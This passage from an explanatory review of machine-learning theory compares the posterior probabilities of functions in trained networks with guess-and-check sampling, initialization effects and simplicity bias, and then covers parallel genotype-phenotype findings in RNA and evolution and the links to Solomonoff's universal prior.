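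Closely related methods with similar errors don't always agree this well. The researchers also used the neural tangent kernel to model training with infinitely small steps. This model's average error was 1.69%, but it missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs.

The probability that SGD finds a function also correlated with the function's posterior probability for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, an LSTM on film reviews, and a small network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. Four other optimizers gave broadly similar results on MNIST. The match was less exact when the researchers trained with cross-entropy loss, possibly because they then had to approximate the posterior by expectation propagation.

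These comparisons cover only functions that training finds often enough to be counted. For the MNIST network, the estimated posterior probability fell roughly exponentially as the number of test errors rose. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that P_SGD(f|S) falls the same way, but nobody could train enough networks to find the functions with many errors. Larger test sets also require too many runs, since doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number needed.

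### Where training departs from the posterior

The optimizer's settings made a measurable difference. With the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, the same MNIST network had the following errors:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times standard | 2.14% |

The architecture and prior were the same in all four cases, so changing the batch size alone could more than double the error. This difference matters to practitioners, but it is small compared with the unbiased learner's 50% error.

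Training departed much further from the posterior when the researchers randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels. The trained networks then had an average test error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior. The functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior draws, but for only 24.3% of the training runs. Training thus found nearly all the functions that the posterior favours, but most runs ended at other functions, which generalized worse.

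Mingard and colleagues explain the contrast in terms of basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function takes up vastly more of the parameter space than another, it will probably have a larger basin too, unless the optimizer is enormously biased the other way. With randomized labels, the posterior favours low-error functions less strongly, so other influences on the optimizer have more effect. The argument is heuristic, but it fits another of their results. On clean MNIST labels, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, the posterior became more concentrated and matched SGD more closely.

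### Guess-and-check without a Gaussian process

Guess-and-check can test networks of finite width directly, but it soon needs too many draws as the training set grows. A network with no bias towards particular functions would need an average of 2^32 draws, about 4.3 billion, to fit 32 examples with two possible labels. For 30 examples with ten possible labels, it would need 10^30. A useful prior reduces these numbers, but not enough to make the method practical for training sets of ordinary size.

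In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) reported that networks found without gradients generalized about as well as networks trained with them. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that parameter settings that generalize well fill most of the volume of settings that fit the training data. SGD would then find settings that generalize well mainly because they make up most of those that fit the data.

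Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, came to a different conclusion. They compared random and SGD-trained networks that fit up to 32 examples with two labels, and the random networks generalized worse. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD but not when found by guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse with both methods, which they attribute to the architecture.

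Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier finding by Chiang and colleagues to the initialization and the normalization of the loss. The starting weights can strongly affect which solution SGD finds, so a poor choice could make SGD look no better than random search. But even a decisive result on 32 examples would be weak evidence about ordinary training sets.

In *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found support for the volume hypothesis with larger training sets. They adapted methods for simulating molecules to estimate how much of the parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. For many of their models, the test performance with the most volume at low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, however, this advantage disappeared once the network was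 wide enough.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the volume around a trained network, which indicates how likely random sampling is to land near that solution. Testing the volume hypothesis would also require knowing the volume of all the other solutions that fit the training data and how well they generalize.

### Counting networks with a random walk

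*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* notes that the conflicting experiments used very different amounts of data, and examines the range between those amounts. It studies small convolutional networks that sort MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images into ten classes after training on 30, 300 or 600 examples. Every weight is either −1 or 1, so the number of possible networks is finite, although the smallest architecture has 2^75,958 of them.

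Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that label A training examples and Q test examples correctly. Nearly all settings that fit every training example have a test accuracy close to the most common one, so guess-and-check would almost certainly end up near that accuracy.

Random draws can't measure these counts because almost no settings fit the training data. The researchers used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that estimates counts by a random walk:

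1. Start with an estimated count of 1 for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), using the current estimates, or always if this ratio is above 1. If the change isn't accepted, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor c, which is about 2.72 at first.
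5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the walk has visited all pairs about equally often. Then replace c with its square root and continue until c is almost exactly 1.

If the estimate is 1,000 for the current pair and 100,000 for the proposed one, the walk accepts the change only one time in 100. It spends less time on common pairs, and more on rare ones, than their counts imply. With fixed estimates, the time spent on a pair is proportional to its true count divided by its estimated count. If the walk visits all pairs equally often, this ratio is the same for every pair, so the estimates are correct up to a common factor.

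To save time, the researchers considered only settings with at most five training errors, and only a range of ten percentage points in test accuracy around the peak. The longest calculation still took 645 hours.

They then trained the same architectures with a gradient method designed for binary weights. Each cell of the table lists the test accuracy expected from random sampling, then the average for gradient descent that uses all the training examples at every step.

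| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
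| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Random sampling achieves 38% to 51% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing with 30 examples, and 83% to 91% with 600. Gradient descent is still better in every case, but the architecture alone is enough for most of the improvement with a few hundred examples.

The researchers conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier experiments. They made 12 comparisons of random sampling with either full gradient descent or SGD. All 12 gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 training examples, but four widened between 300 and 600. Three of these widened by only about one percentage point, less than the variation between training runs. The fourth, for the deeper MNIST network under full gradient descent, grew from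 8.3 to 12.6 points.

The conclusion also depends on measuring the advantage in percentage points. With 30 examples, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent for the base MNIST network, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Random sampling clearly improves with more data, but these results don't establish that it will eventually match gradient descent.

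Wider networks did slightly better under random sampling in five of the six comparisons, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The researchers think that such differences depend on the networks and datasets. They also caution that binary weights and small architectures differ from ordinary practice.

SGD's advantage over random sampling here comes from the gradient, not from the randomness of its batches. Full gradient descent, which has no batch noise, had a higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, network and training set size.

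A proof that guess-and-check works need not show that it works as well as SGD. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the earlier bounds for guess-and-check to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. This bound grows with W, so it is weak for very wide networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) also studies the volume hypothesis theoretically in simplified cases.

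### Does training forget where it started?

SGD's results can depend strongly on the scale of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR10 from starting weights of many scales. They define initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across these scales.

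With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, SGD fit at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale of starting weights. Yet the test accuracy of a nine-layer ResNet was 85.0% with the smallest starting weights and 58.6% with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data) left this difference essentially unchanged. Adam, with the same learning rate and batch size, reduced it to 4.3 percentage points.

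This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that SGD samples the posterior. The networks use batch normalization, which, like layer normalization, largely cancels the overall scale of the weights. Changing that scale should therefore have little effect on the prior or the posterior. If so, most of the 26.5 points must come from how SGD moves through parameter space, and SGD can't be sampling the posterior at every one of these scales.

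Das and colleagues propose that SGD forgets its starting scale at a rate that depends on

T_SGD = (1/b) × Σ η_k²,

where b is the batch size, η_k is the learning rate at step k, and the sum runs over all steps. Halving the batch size doubles both 1/b and the number of steps per epoch, so it multiplies T_SGD by four. Multiplying the learning rate by ten multiplies T_SGD by 100. The table compares the measured differences with this quantity, assuming equal numbers of epochs and the same pattern of change in the learning rate.

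| Learning rate | Batch size | T_SGD relative to the first row | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The differences fall almost steadily as T_SGD rises. This also explains why training for 5,000 epochs didn't help. At a fixed learning rate, training about 17 times as long increases T_SGD by only the same factor.

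A penalty of strength λ on large weights speeds up forgetting, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction of about λη_k. If nothing else changed the weights, they would shrink to about e^(−T) of their starting size, where T = λ × Σ η_k. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the difference in accuracy fell to 0.3 points at both batch sizes. With well-tuned SGD that used momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the training images, there was no measurable difference, and accuracy reached 94.2%.

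Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias is the architecture's prior after training has filtered it. But whether the result depends on the starting point doesn't settle whether training follows the prior. A perfect posterior sampler would give results that don't depend on where it started, yet in the model with two weights, gradient descent samples the posterior precisely because it preserves the starting difference. Initialization memory shows that the training method matters, but testing whether a method follows the posterior requires comparing the functions themselves.

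### How much does the optimizer add?

The prior seems to contribute most when the data are plentiful, the labels are clean and the task suits the architecture. In the MNIST experiment with 10,000 examples, the estimated posterior has an error of 1.6%, compared with 50% for an unbiased learner. Changing the optimizer settings only moves the error between about 1% and 3%. The prior is therefore enough to explain why such a network generalizes, though gradient descent is still needed to find the solution in a reasonable time.

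With 30 examples and ten classes, by contrast, the optimizer accounts for about half or more of the improvement over guessing. The training method also matters greatly when labels are noisy or starting weights are badly scaled, and it can make generalization worse as well as better. The CIFAR10 networks that started from the largest weights had an accuracy shortfall of more than 26 percentage points, which is too large to count as fine-tuning, although they still labelled 58.6% of test images correctly, nearly six times the rate of guessing.

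The contributions of the prior and the optimizer cannot be split into fixed percentages, because they overlap. An optimizer may favour the same simple functions that already fill most of the parameter space that fits the training data. The optimizer's bias can then look unnecessary when random sampling succeeds, even though it would have led to these functions without the prior.

SGD agrees most closely with the posterior when the posterior is estimated with Gaussian processes, which leave out feature learning. In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) instead approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling, and found larger differences from SGD. The assumption that SGD follows the posterior is therefore best supported for wide networks on easy tasks, and much less certain for the networks that practitioners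 use on harder tasks.

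## Does the same bias shape biological evolution?

Biologists studied maps of this kind before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. A genotype-phenotype map takes a genetic sequence (the genotype) to the structure or trait it produces (the phenotype). Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, and some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. Mutation changes genotypes at random, and selection determines which of the results spread. As with gradient descent, the question is whether evolution mostly arrives at the phenotypes that random genotypes produce most often.

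### Many sequences, few common structures

RNA is the best-studied example. An RNA molecule is a chain built from four chemical letters: A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself, and some letters bond in pairs, mainly G with C and A with U. The pattern of bonds is the molecule's secondary structure. Biologists write it with a dot for each unpaired letter and a pair of brackets for each bond, so ((((....)))) is a hairpin in which four bonds close a loop of four letters.

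Many sequences fold into the same hairpin. The four loop letters have 4^4 = 256 combinations, many of which leave the bonds in place, and an A and a U can often replace a bonded G and C. Structures with more bonds and branches usually constrain more letters, so fewer sequences produce them.

There are about 1.1 × 10^12 RNA sequences of 20 letters. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace of All Possible Shapes*, the most common structure at this length has about 10^10 times as many sequences as the rarest, and at 100 letters the estimated ratio is more than 10^50. A small fraction of the structures therefore accounts for most of the sequences. Real molecules can switch between several structures, and *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) reports that the map remains uneven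 after accounting for this.

An RNA sequence corresponds to a setting of a network's parameters, and the structure it folds into corresponds to the function the network computes. The fraction of sequences that fold into a structure corresponds to P(f). The physicist Ard Louis and his colleagues at Oxford came to neural networks through work on RNA. They modelled evolving RNA in 2014, and in 2018 Dingle and colleagues used RNA as a main test of the simplicity bias bound. Camargo and Louis, two of the three researchers behind that bound, then applied it to neural networks with Valle Pérez.

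### The arrival of the frequent

Selection can favour a phenotype only after mutation has produced it. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated how long this takes. Suppose a population of N individuals, each with L genetic letters, has settled on one phenotype. Each letter mutates with probability μ per generation, and a mutation produces a particular new phenotype with probability φ. If the population is diverse enough, the median time until the new phenotype first appears is

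T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ) generations.

The time is inversely proportional to φ. In less diverse populations the other factors change, but this relationship stays the same.

A population of 10,000 genomes, each 100 letters long, produces about ten mutations per generation if the mutation rate is μ = 10^(−5) per letter. The median waiting time is then 69 generations for a phenotype with frequency φ = 10^(−3) and 69 million generations for one that is a million times rarer, with φ = 10^(−9).

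If the common phenotype has a fitness advantage of 1% over the current one, only about 2% of the mutants that have it spread, and the rest die out by chance. The common phenotype arises once every 100 generations, so it takes about 5,000 generations to produce a mutant that spreads, and this mutant's descendants need roughly another 2,000 to take over. The probability that the rare phenotype has appeared even once by then is about 1 in 14,000, whether its advantage would have been 2% or 200%.

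Schaper and Louis compared their theory with simulations of short RNA molecules. They started 100 individuals on a common structure from which single mutations could reach 8,638 others. After two billion generations, the simulations had produced 4,933 of these structures. A structure's overall frequency only roughly predicted how soon it appeared, because some common structures were more than one mutation away from every sequence with the starting structure.

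In another simulation, two structures were fitter than the starting one, and no single mutation led from either to the other. Schaper and Louis found that the more accessible structure was much more likely to take over, even when the other was much fitter. They call this effect the "arrival of the frequent", after the botanist Hugo de Vries's remark that natural selection can explain the survival of the fittest but not the arrival of the fittest.

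Common phenotypes also have a second advantage, known as the "survival of the flattest". Their genotypes tend to have many neighbours with the same phenotype, so mutations change the phenotype less often. This effect matters mainly at high mutation rates and acts among phenotypes that already exist. The arrival of the frequent, by contrast, has its strongest effect when the rare phenotype never appears at all.

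### Symmetry in protein complexes

Neither effect requires common phenotypes to be simple. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect that they will be. A symmetric structure repeats its parts, so it needs fewer instructions and leaves more of the genotype free to vary. Random mutations should therefore produce symmetric structures more often. The paper examines three biological systems, using a model of self-assembling tiles for the first.

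| System | What varies | Output | Measure of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein complexes | Surfaces where proteins bind | Pattern of bonds between units | Smallest number of interface types that can assemble the complex |
| Polyominoes, a model of these complexes | 384 bits describing 16 square tiles | Shape the tiles form | Number of interfaces in the shortest description found |
| RNA | Sequence of 30 or 100 letters | Secondary structure | LZ complexity of the structure |
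| Model of the yeast cell cycle | 156 chemical parameters | Rises and falls of one concentration, as 50 bits | LZ complexity |

Many proteins work in complexes of several units. A ring of six identical units has a complexity of only 2, because one patch on each unit binds to a second patch on the next. The researchers analysed 34,287 known complexes with 120 patterns of bonds. Among complexes of six units, symmetric patterns were far more common than in a list of all possible patterns.

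The tile model shows how this could happen without selection for symmetry. A genome specifies which sides of the tiles stick together, and the tiles then assemble into a shape called a polyomino. In simulated evolution, all shapes of 16 tiles shared the highest fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 have fourfold rotational symmetry. These 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population, roughly 230,000 times their share of all 16-tile shapes.

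Selection explains why the populations ended up with 16-tile shapes but not why those shapes were symmetric, because every 16-tile shape was equally fit. How often a shape appeared in a sample of 10^8 random genomes predicted how often evolution arrived at it. The result was similar for other mutation rates and for randomly assigned fitness values.

Real protein complexes showed nearly the same relationship between frequency and complexity as the polyominoes. Johnston and colleagues attribute some of this agreement to chance, since flat square tiles are a crude model of proteins. The simulation shows that biased variation is enough to produce a strong preference for symmetry. It can't rule out a role for selection in real cells, where symmetric complexes may also work better.

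### RNA in nature and a gene network

The RNA comparison comes closer to a direct test, because researchers can calculate how often random sequences fold into a given structure and then look for it in nature. About three million structures are possible for RNA 30 letters long, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them. Structures that were common among random sequences were also common in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. At 100 letters, natural structures rarely repeat exactly, so Johnston and colleagues grouped them by broad shape. The correlation was then 0.92, but it was calculated from only about 16 shapes.

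*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports that RNA of 126 letters can form about 10^12 broad shapes, of which a database of functional molecules contained 68. All 68 were among the 96 shapes that random sequences produce most often.

These molecules still depend on selection, because a random sequence with the right shape would probably not perform their function. But the selected shapes seem to be among those that mutation produces most readily. A database also contains what biologists have chosen to study, so it is not a random sample of nature. Johnston and colleagues found similar patterns in a second database and with different methods of predicting structures, so the pattern is less likely to be a result of those choices.

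The evidence from the gene network is weaker. The yeast model uses 60 equations to describe how molecules regulate cell division. The researchers drew five million random sets of parameters and recorded how the concentration of one molecular complex rose and fell over a cycle. Simple curves were much more probable than complex ones, and the natural curve was the simplest and most probable. However, this is only one natural example. The researchers also drew each parameter from between a quarter and twice its natural value, which may have favoured curves like the natural one.

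### Dawkins's biomorphs

Martin and colleagues looked for the same effects in biomorphs, a model of bodily form. Biomorphs are branching figures drawn by a short program, which Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate the power of selection in his book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Each biomorph has nine genes, which are whole numbers. The first eight set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches.

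Limiting the genes to a small range gave 46,118,408 genotypes. The researchers drew each figure on a grid of 30 by 30 pixels and treated figures with the same pixels as one phenotype. Of the roughly 9.8 million phenotypes, about nine million had only two genotypes each, while some had 100,000 or more. The common figures were all simple.

Much of this bias arises because a figure that stops branching early leaves some of its genes unused. Each unused gene can take any of seven values without changing the figure, so it multiplies the number of genotypes that produce the figure by seven. But a bias towards simple figures remained when the researchers held the ninth gene at its highest value, so that every gene was used. For example, many genotypes still produce a single vertical line, because lines of different lengths overlap.

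The researchers then simulated competition between two figures, both fitter than the starting one. Mutations from the starting figure produced the common one about 50 times as often as the rare one, which was the fitter of the two. In a population of 500, the common figure should arise about once in 230 generations and the rare one about once in 12,000. For every combination of fitness advantages tested, the common figure was likely to take over before the rare one appeared, so the rare one was unlikely to win.

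Bias in variation outweighed selection here because beneficial mutations were rare and the common figure could spread quickly once it arose. No single mutation led from the common figure to the rare one, and the simulation counted only the first takeover. When the common figure had a smaller advantage, it spread more slowly, which gave the rare one more time to appear. In Schaper and Louis's RNA simulations, higher mutation rates also made the rarer structure more likely to appear.

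Selection can reach very rare forms if it rewards the steps along the way. Martin and colleagues considered a beetle-shaped biomorph that only four genotypes produce, so a random genotype produces it with a probability of about 9 × 10^(−8). The shortest path to it from a single dot takes 13 mutations, with 18 possible at each step. A random walk follows one particular path of this kind with a probability of about 5 × 10^(−17). If selection kept every correct step and rejected all others, reaching the beetle would take about 13 × 18 = 234 mutations on average.

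The bias also can't favour one phenotype over another if both are equally rare. Most of the figures that Dawkins illustrated are complex, and Martin and colleagues estimate that few genotypes produce each one. If only such figures mattered for survival, bias in variation would have little influence on which of them evolved.

### One mutation at a time

The original bound concerns completely random genotypes, whereas a mutation starts from an existing phenotype. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a version for such changes:

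P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(y|x)−b).

Here P(x→y) is the probability that a mutation turns phenotype x into y, and K̃(y|x) estimates how much information is needed to describe y when x is known. The researchers usually calculated it as K̃(xy) − K̃(x), where xy is the two strings joined. K̃(y|x) is small if y is simple, but also if y is complex and closely resembles x, because most of y can then be copied from x.

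They applied three increasingly strict tests to each starting phenotype. First, the probability of a change had to fall as conditional complexity rose. Second, the highest probabilities had to lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Third, the slope of that line had to match the theory. The table gives the approximate share of starting phenotypes that passed each test and all earlier ones.

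| Map | Probability falls | Roughly straight limit | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily biological clock | 95% | 75% | 47% |
| Gene regulation by a random matrix | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Seal teeth, complexity based on cusps | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| Polyominoes | 39% | 11% | 3% |
| Simplified proteins on a grid | 49% | 23% | 22% |

The bound worked best for teeth, although using a second measure of tooth complexity lowered the final figure to about 51%. It worked poorly for polyominoes, perhaps partly because this version of the model had only 22 shapes, which leaves few points for a statistical test. Dingle and colleagues conclude that transitions can be predicted to some degree from phenotypes alone, without knowing the underlying map.

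The matrix map has no simplicity bias when its inputs are completely random, yet most of its starting phenotypes passed the first test, with a weak correlation. This is probably because a small mutation often leaves much of the output unchanged. A phenotype can therefore pass this test because offspring resemble their parents, even if the map has no general bias towards simple forms.

### Is symmetry common because it is useful?

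Natural selection is an older explanation for symmetry. According to *Lessons from nature* (2026), radial symmetry helps aquatic animals float with currents, while matching left and right sides help animals swim in a chosen direction and move efficiently on land and in the air. If symmetric forms work better, selection could make them common even if mutation produced all forms equally often. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2022 paper, Louis says that biologists have disagreed for decades about whether biased variation affects the outcome of evolution.

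In *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures* (2022), Ocklenburg and Mundorf called Johnston and colleagues' account of symmetry "too one-sided", objecting that it neglected selection for asymmetry. Their main example was the human brain. In a large imaging study, 91.1% of cortical regions differed significantly in surface area between the left and right sides, and 76.5% differed in thickness. Specialized halves may let a brain handle several tasks at once, save energy by avoiding duplication, and keep the two sides from interfering with each other in controlling movement.

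The percentages measure how widespread the differences are, but not how large. With 17,141 people, the study could detect very small differences, and Ocklenburg and Mundorf accept that the two halves look roughly symmetric at first glance. Their stronger point is that a useful asymmetry can persist even if mutation favours symmetry.

In their *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues agreed that asymmetry can be useful and noted that even protein complexes deviate slightly from perfect symmetry. They added that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity. For example, the branching of lungs and blood vessels follows a simple rule but need not be symmetric. The two sides disagree more about how much each force contributes than about whether both exist.

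The reply predicts that earlier forms should be simpler than later ones, because evolution has had less time to find rare variations. It also predicts that random mutations should usually make structures simpler. The first prediction does little to distinguish between the explanations, since selection that builds complex organs step by step would also start with simple ones. The second is more useful because biologists can examine mutants before selection acts on them. Martin and colleagues cite experiments on mouse teeth in which mutations more often led to simpler shapes, apparently because a more complex tooth requires coordinated changes in several pathways.

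Simple structures that random genotypes rarely produce could provide a sharper test. They should be rare in nature if biased variation determines what evolves, but common if selection favours simplicity or symmetry itself. The RNA results fit the first explanation, because the frequencies of structures in nature follow those among random sequences, but a full test would also need measurements of how well the rare structures work.

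It is also uncertain how far the RNA results extend to whole organisms. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes with small effects, where a population already contains plenty of variation. They think the bias matters most over long periods, when evolution depends on new forms.

### How far does the comparison with training go?

Evolution and training both search a highly redundant space step by step, so both are likely to find an output with many inputs before one with few. Johnston and colleagues cite the similarity between SGD and random sampling as support for their account of evolution. The closest parallel to training is the polyomino simulation, where all 16-tile shapes were equally fit, just as all interpolating functions have the same number of training errors. The search mostly ended at the shapes with the most inputs.

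The main difference between evolution and gradient descent is that mutations arise regardless of their usefulness and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. In the arrival of the frequent, selection can't favour a rare phenotype until it appears, however fit it would be. But the gradient can lead a network towards a rare function long before the network computes it. So we can't conclude from the biological argument that training must end at common functions.

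A common phenotype can also prevail over a fitter one in evolution, so the arrival of the frequent explains why evolution may miss the best solution. In neural networks, the same bias does not worsen the fit to the training data and is supposed to explain why the networks do well on new data.

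## Is the prior an approximation to a universal prior?

Ray Solomonoff designed a prior that favours simple outputs, whereas nobody designed the priors of random neural networks or folding RNA. In 1964 he made his prior the basis of a general theory of prediction, which some computer scientists regard as an ideal that learning methods should approach. If random networks had roughly the same prior, the theory might help to explain why they generalize. Mingard and colleagues consider the link worth exploring, but the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff induction* that the link adds little.

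### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose coin tosses supply the program of a universal machine, as in Levin's coding theorem, but the machine may go on printing forever. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. To predict what follows x, one divides two of these probabilities:

probability that y comes next = M(xy) / M(x).

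For example, suppose only two programs print the data seen so far. One has 20 bits and continues with a 0, and the other has 35 bits and continues with a 1. The odds in favour of 0 are then 2^15 (32,768) to 1. If the next bit is a 1, the short program is ruled out and the long one determines all later predictions.

The most important property of this prior is dominance. A probability distribution μ is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities. For every computable μ, there is a constant c above zero such that

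M(x) ≥ c × μ(x) for every string x.

This holds because one can write M as a weighted average of all computable distributions, together with some defective ones whose probabilities add up to less than one. If μ has weight w in this average, M(x) is at least w × μ(x), since the other terms can't be negative. Taking logarithms gives

log2(1/M(x)) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + log2(1/w).

These logarithms measure prediction errors. A predictor's loss is log2(1/p) bits when it gave probability p to what happened, and its total loss on a string x is log2(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to x. If w is 2^(−100), M's total loss is at most 100 bits more than μ's on a string of any length. Over a million predictions, the difference averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. If μ generates the data, M's predictions also converge to those of μ with probability one.

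### Why no network can have this prior

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg uses an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963 to explain why this is true of any prior with the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while another computable predictor, which gives each bit of this sequence a probability of one, has no loss. The gap between their total losses grows without limit, so no computable predictor dominates all the others.

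Leonid Levin avoided the contradiction by widening the class of allowed distributions. A program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, and M dominates all distributions that can be approximated this way. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, so its estimates can move up and down. Someone who stops the calculation therefore can't tell how far the current estimate is from the true prediction.

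If a network's weights have finite precision, its prior is computable, because a program could in principle try every setting, so Putnam's construction applies. The construction goes through the inputs in a fixed order and gives each one a label whose probability under the prior, given the labels chosen so far, is at most 1/2. With n input bits, the resulting function has a prior probability of at most 2^(−2^n), which is no more than it would have if all functions were equally probable. Yet a description of the network and the labeling rule is enough to specify the function, and this description is far shorter than 2^n bits when n is large. So for every family of networks with a short description, there is some function with a short program that the networks rarely compute. The networks in the sampling experiments have only seven input bits, so the description would probably be longer than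 the 128 bits needed to list the function's outputs, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them.

### What the two priors share

In the supplement to their paper, Mingard and colleagues see an "interesting qualitative similarity" between Solomonoff's theory and networks that favour simple functions. Both keep every hypothesis under consideration, a principle they associate with Epicurus, and both give simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor. They also point out that networks can't reproduce a universal distribution because networks are computable.

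Like Solomonoff's prior, the prior of random networks makes complex functions improbable. Even strong evidence of this doesn't show that it satisfies dominance, a lower limit on probabilities that prevents simple functions from being very improbable. The simplicity bias bound is only an upper limit, so it allows simple functions that random networks almost never compute.

Loops are one reason for the difference. A short program can compute the parity of an input of any length by looping through the bits and flipping a single stored bit at each 1. An ordinary feedforward network sends its input once through a fixed number of layers, so it needs separate weights for the steps that the loop repeats. A large enough network can still compute parity, but random weights very rarely produce it.

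Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, while a feedforward network performs a fixed amount of computation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior charges for both. It measures the complexity of a string by the smallest value of

program length + log2(running time),

so that a 100-bit program that runs for 2^30 (about a billion) steps counts as 130 bits. Mingard and colleagues note that this prior is computable but lacks some of the universal prior's optimality. It may be a closer match for networks, though it only penalizes long calculations, which a network of fixed depth can't perform at all.

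Universal priors also resemble each other more than network priors do. Any two universal priors agree to within a constant factor that doesn't depend on the string. Mingard and colleagues derive a uniform prior for infinitely wide tanh networks as their depth and weight scale go to infinity. In that limit, a network computes constant 0 with probability 2^(−2^n), while a ReLU network without bias terms does so with probability at least 2^(−n). The ratio of these probabilities grows without bound as n increases, so at most some architectures could approximate a universal prior.

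### What can 128 bits reveal about K?

The claim that networks favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity relies largely on the Lempel-Ziv estimate for 128-bit strings. At this length, the choice of programming language can change which strings are simple. For example, we can modify any universal machine so that the one-bit program 0 prints a chosen patternless 128-bit string, while a program that starts with 1 runs its remaining bits on the original machine. That string then has a complexity of 1, and every other string becomes at most one bit more complex.

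This example is consistent with the theorem that K depends on the language only up to a constant. Sterkenburg explains that the complexities per symbol converge if one picks two languages first and then lets a sequence grow, but if one picks the sequence first, one can find two languages in which its complexities differ by any amount. The Boolean experiments are closer to the second case, because their strings are at most 128 bits long.

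However, nobody designed the LZ measure to suit neural networks. Lempel and Ziv published the underlying algorithm in 1976. The correlation between P(f) and LZ complexity is therefore a real finding, and the modified machine doesn't undermine it. But it concerns repeated patterns in a particular string, and that string depends on the order of the inputs.

The experiments list the inputs in ascending binary order. Another simple choice is a Gray code, in which consecutive inputs differ in a single bit. The table gives the LZ complexity of a few seven-bit functions under both orders.

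| Function | LZ complexity, ascending order | LZ complexity, Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Copy the first bit | 21 | 21 |
| Copy the fourth bit | 28 | 35 |
| Copy the last bit | 21 | 28 |
| Parity of all seven bits | 91 | 21 |

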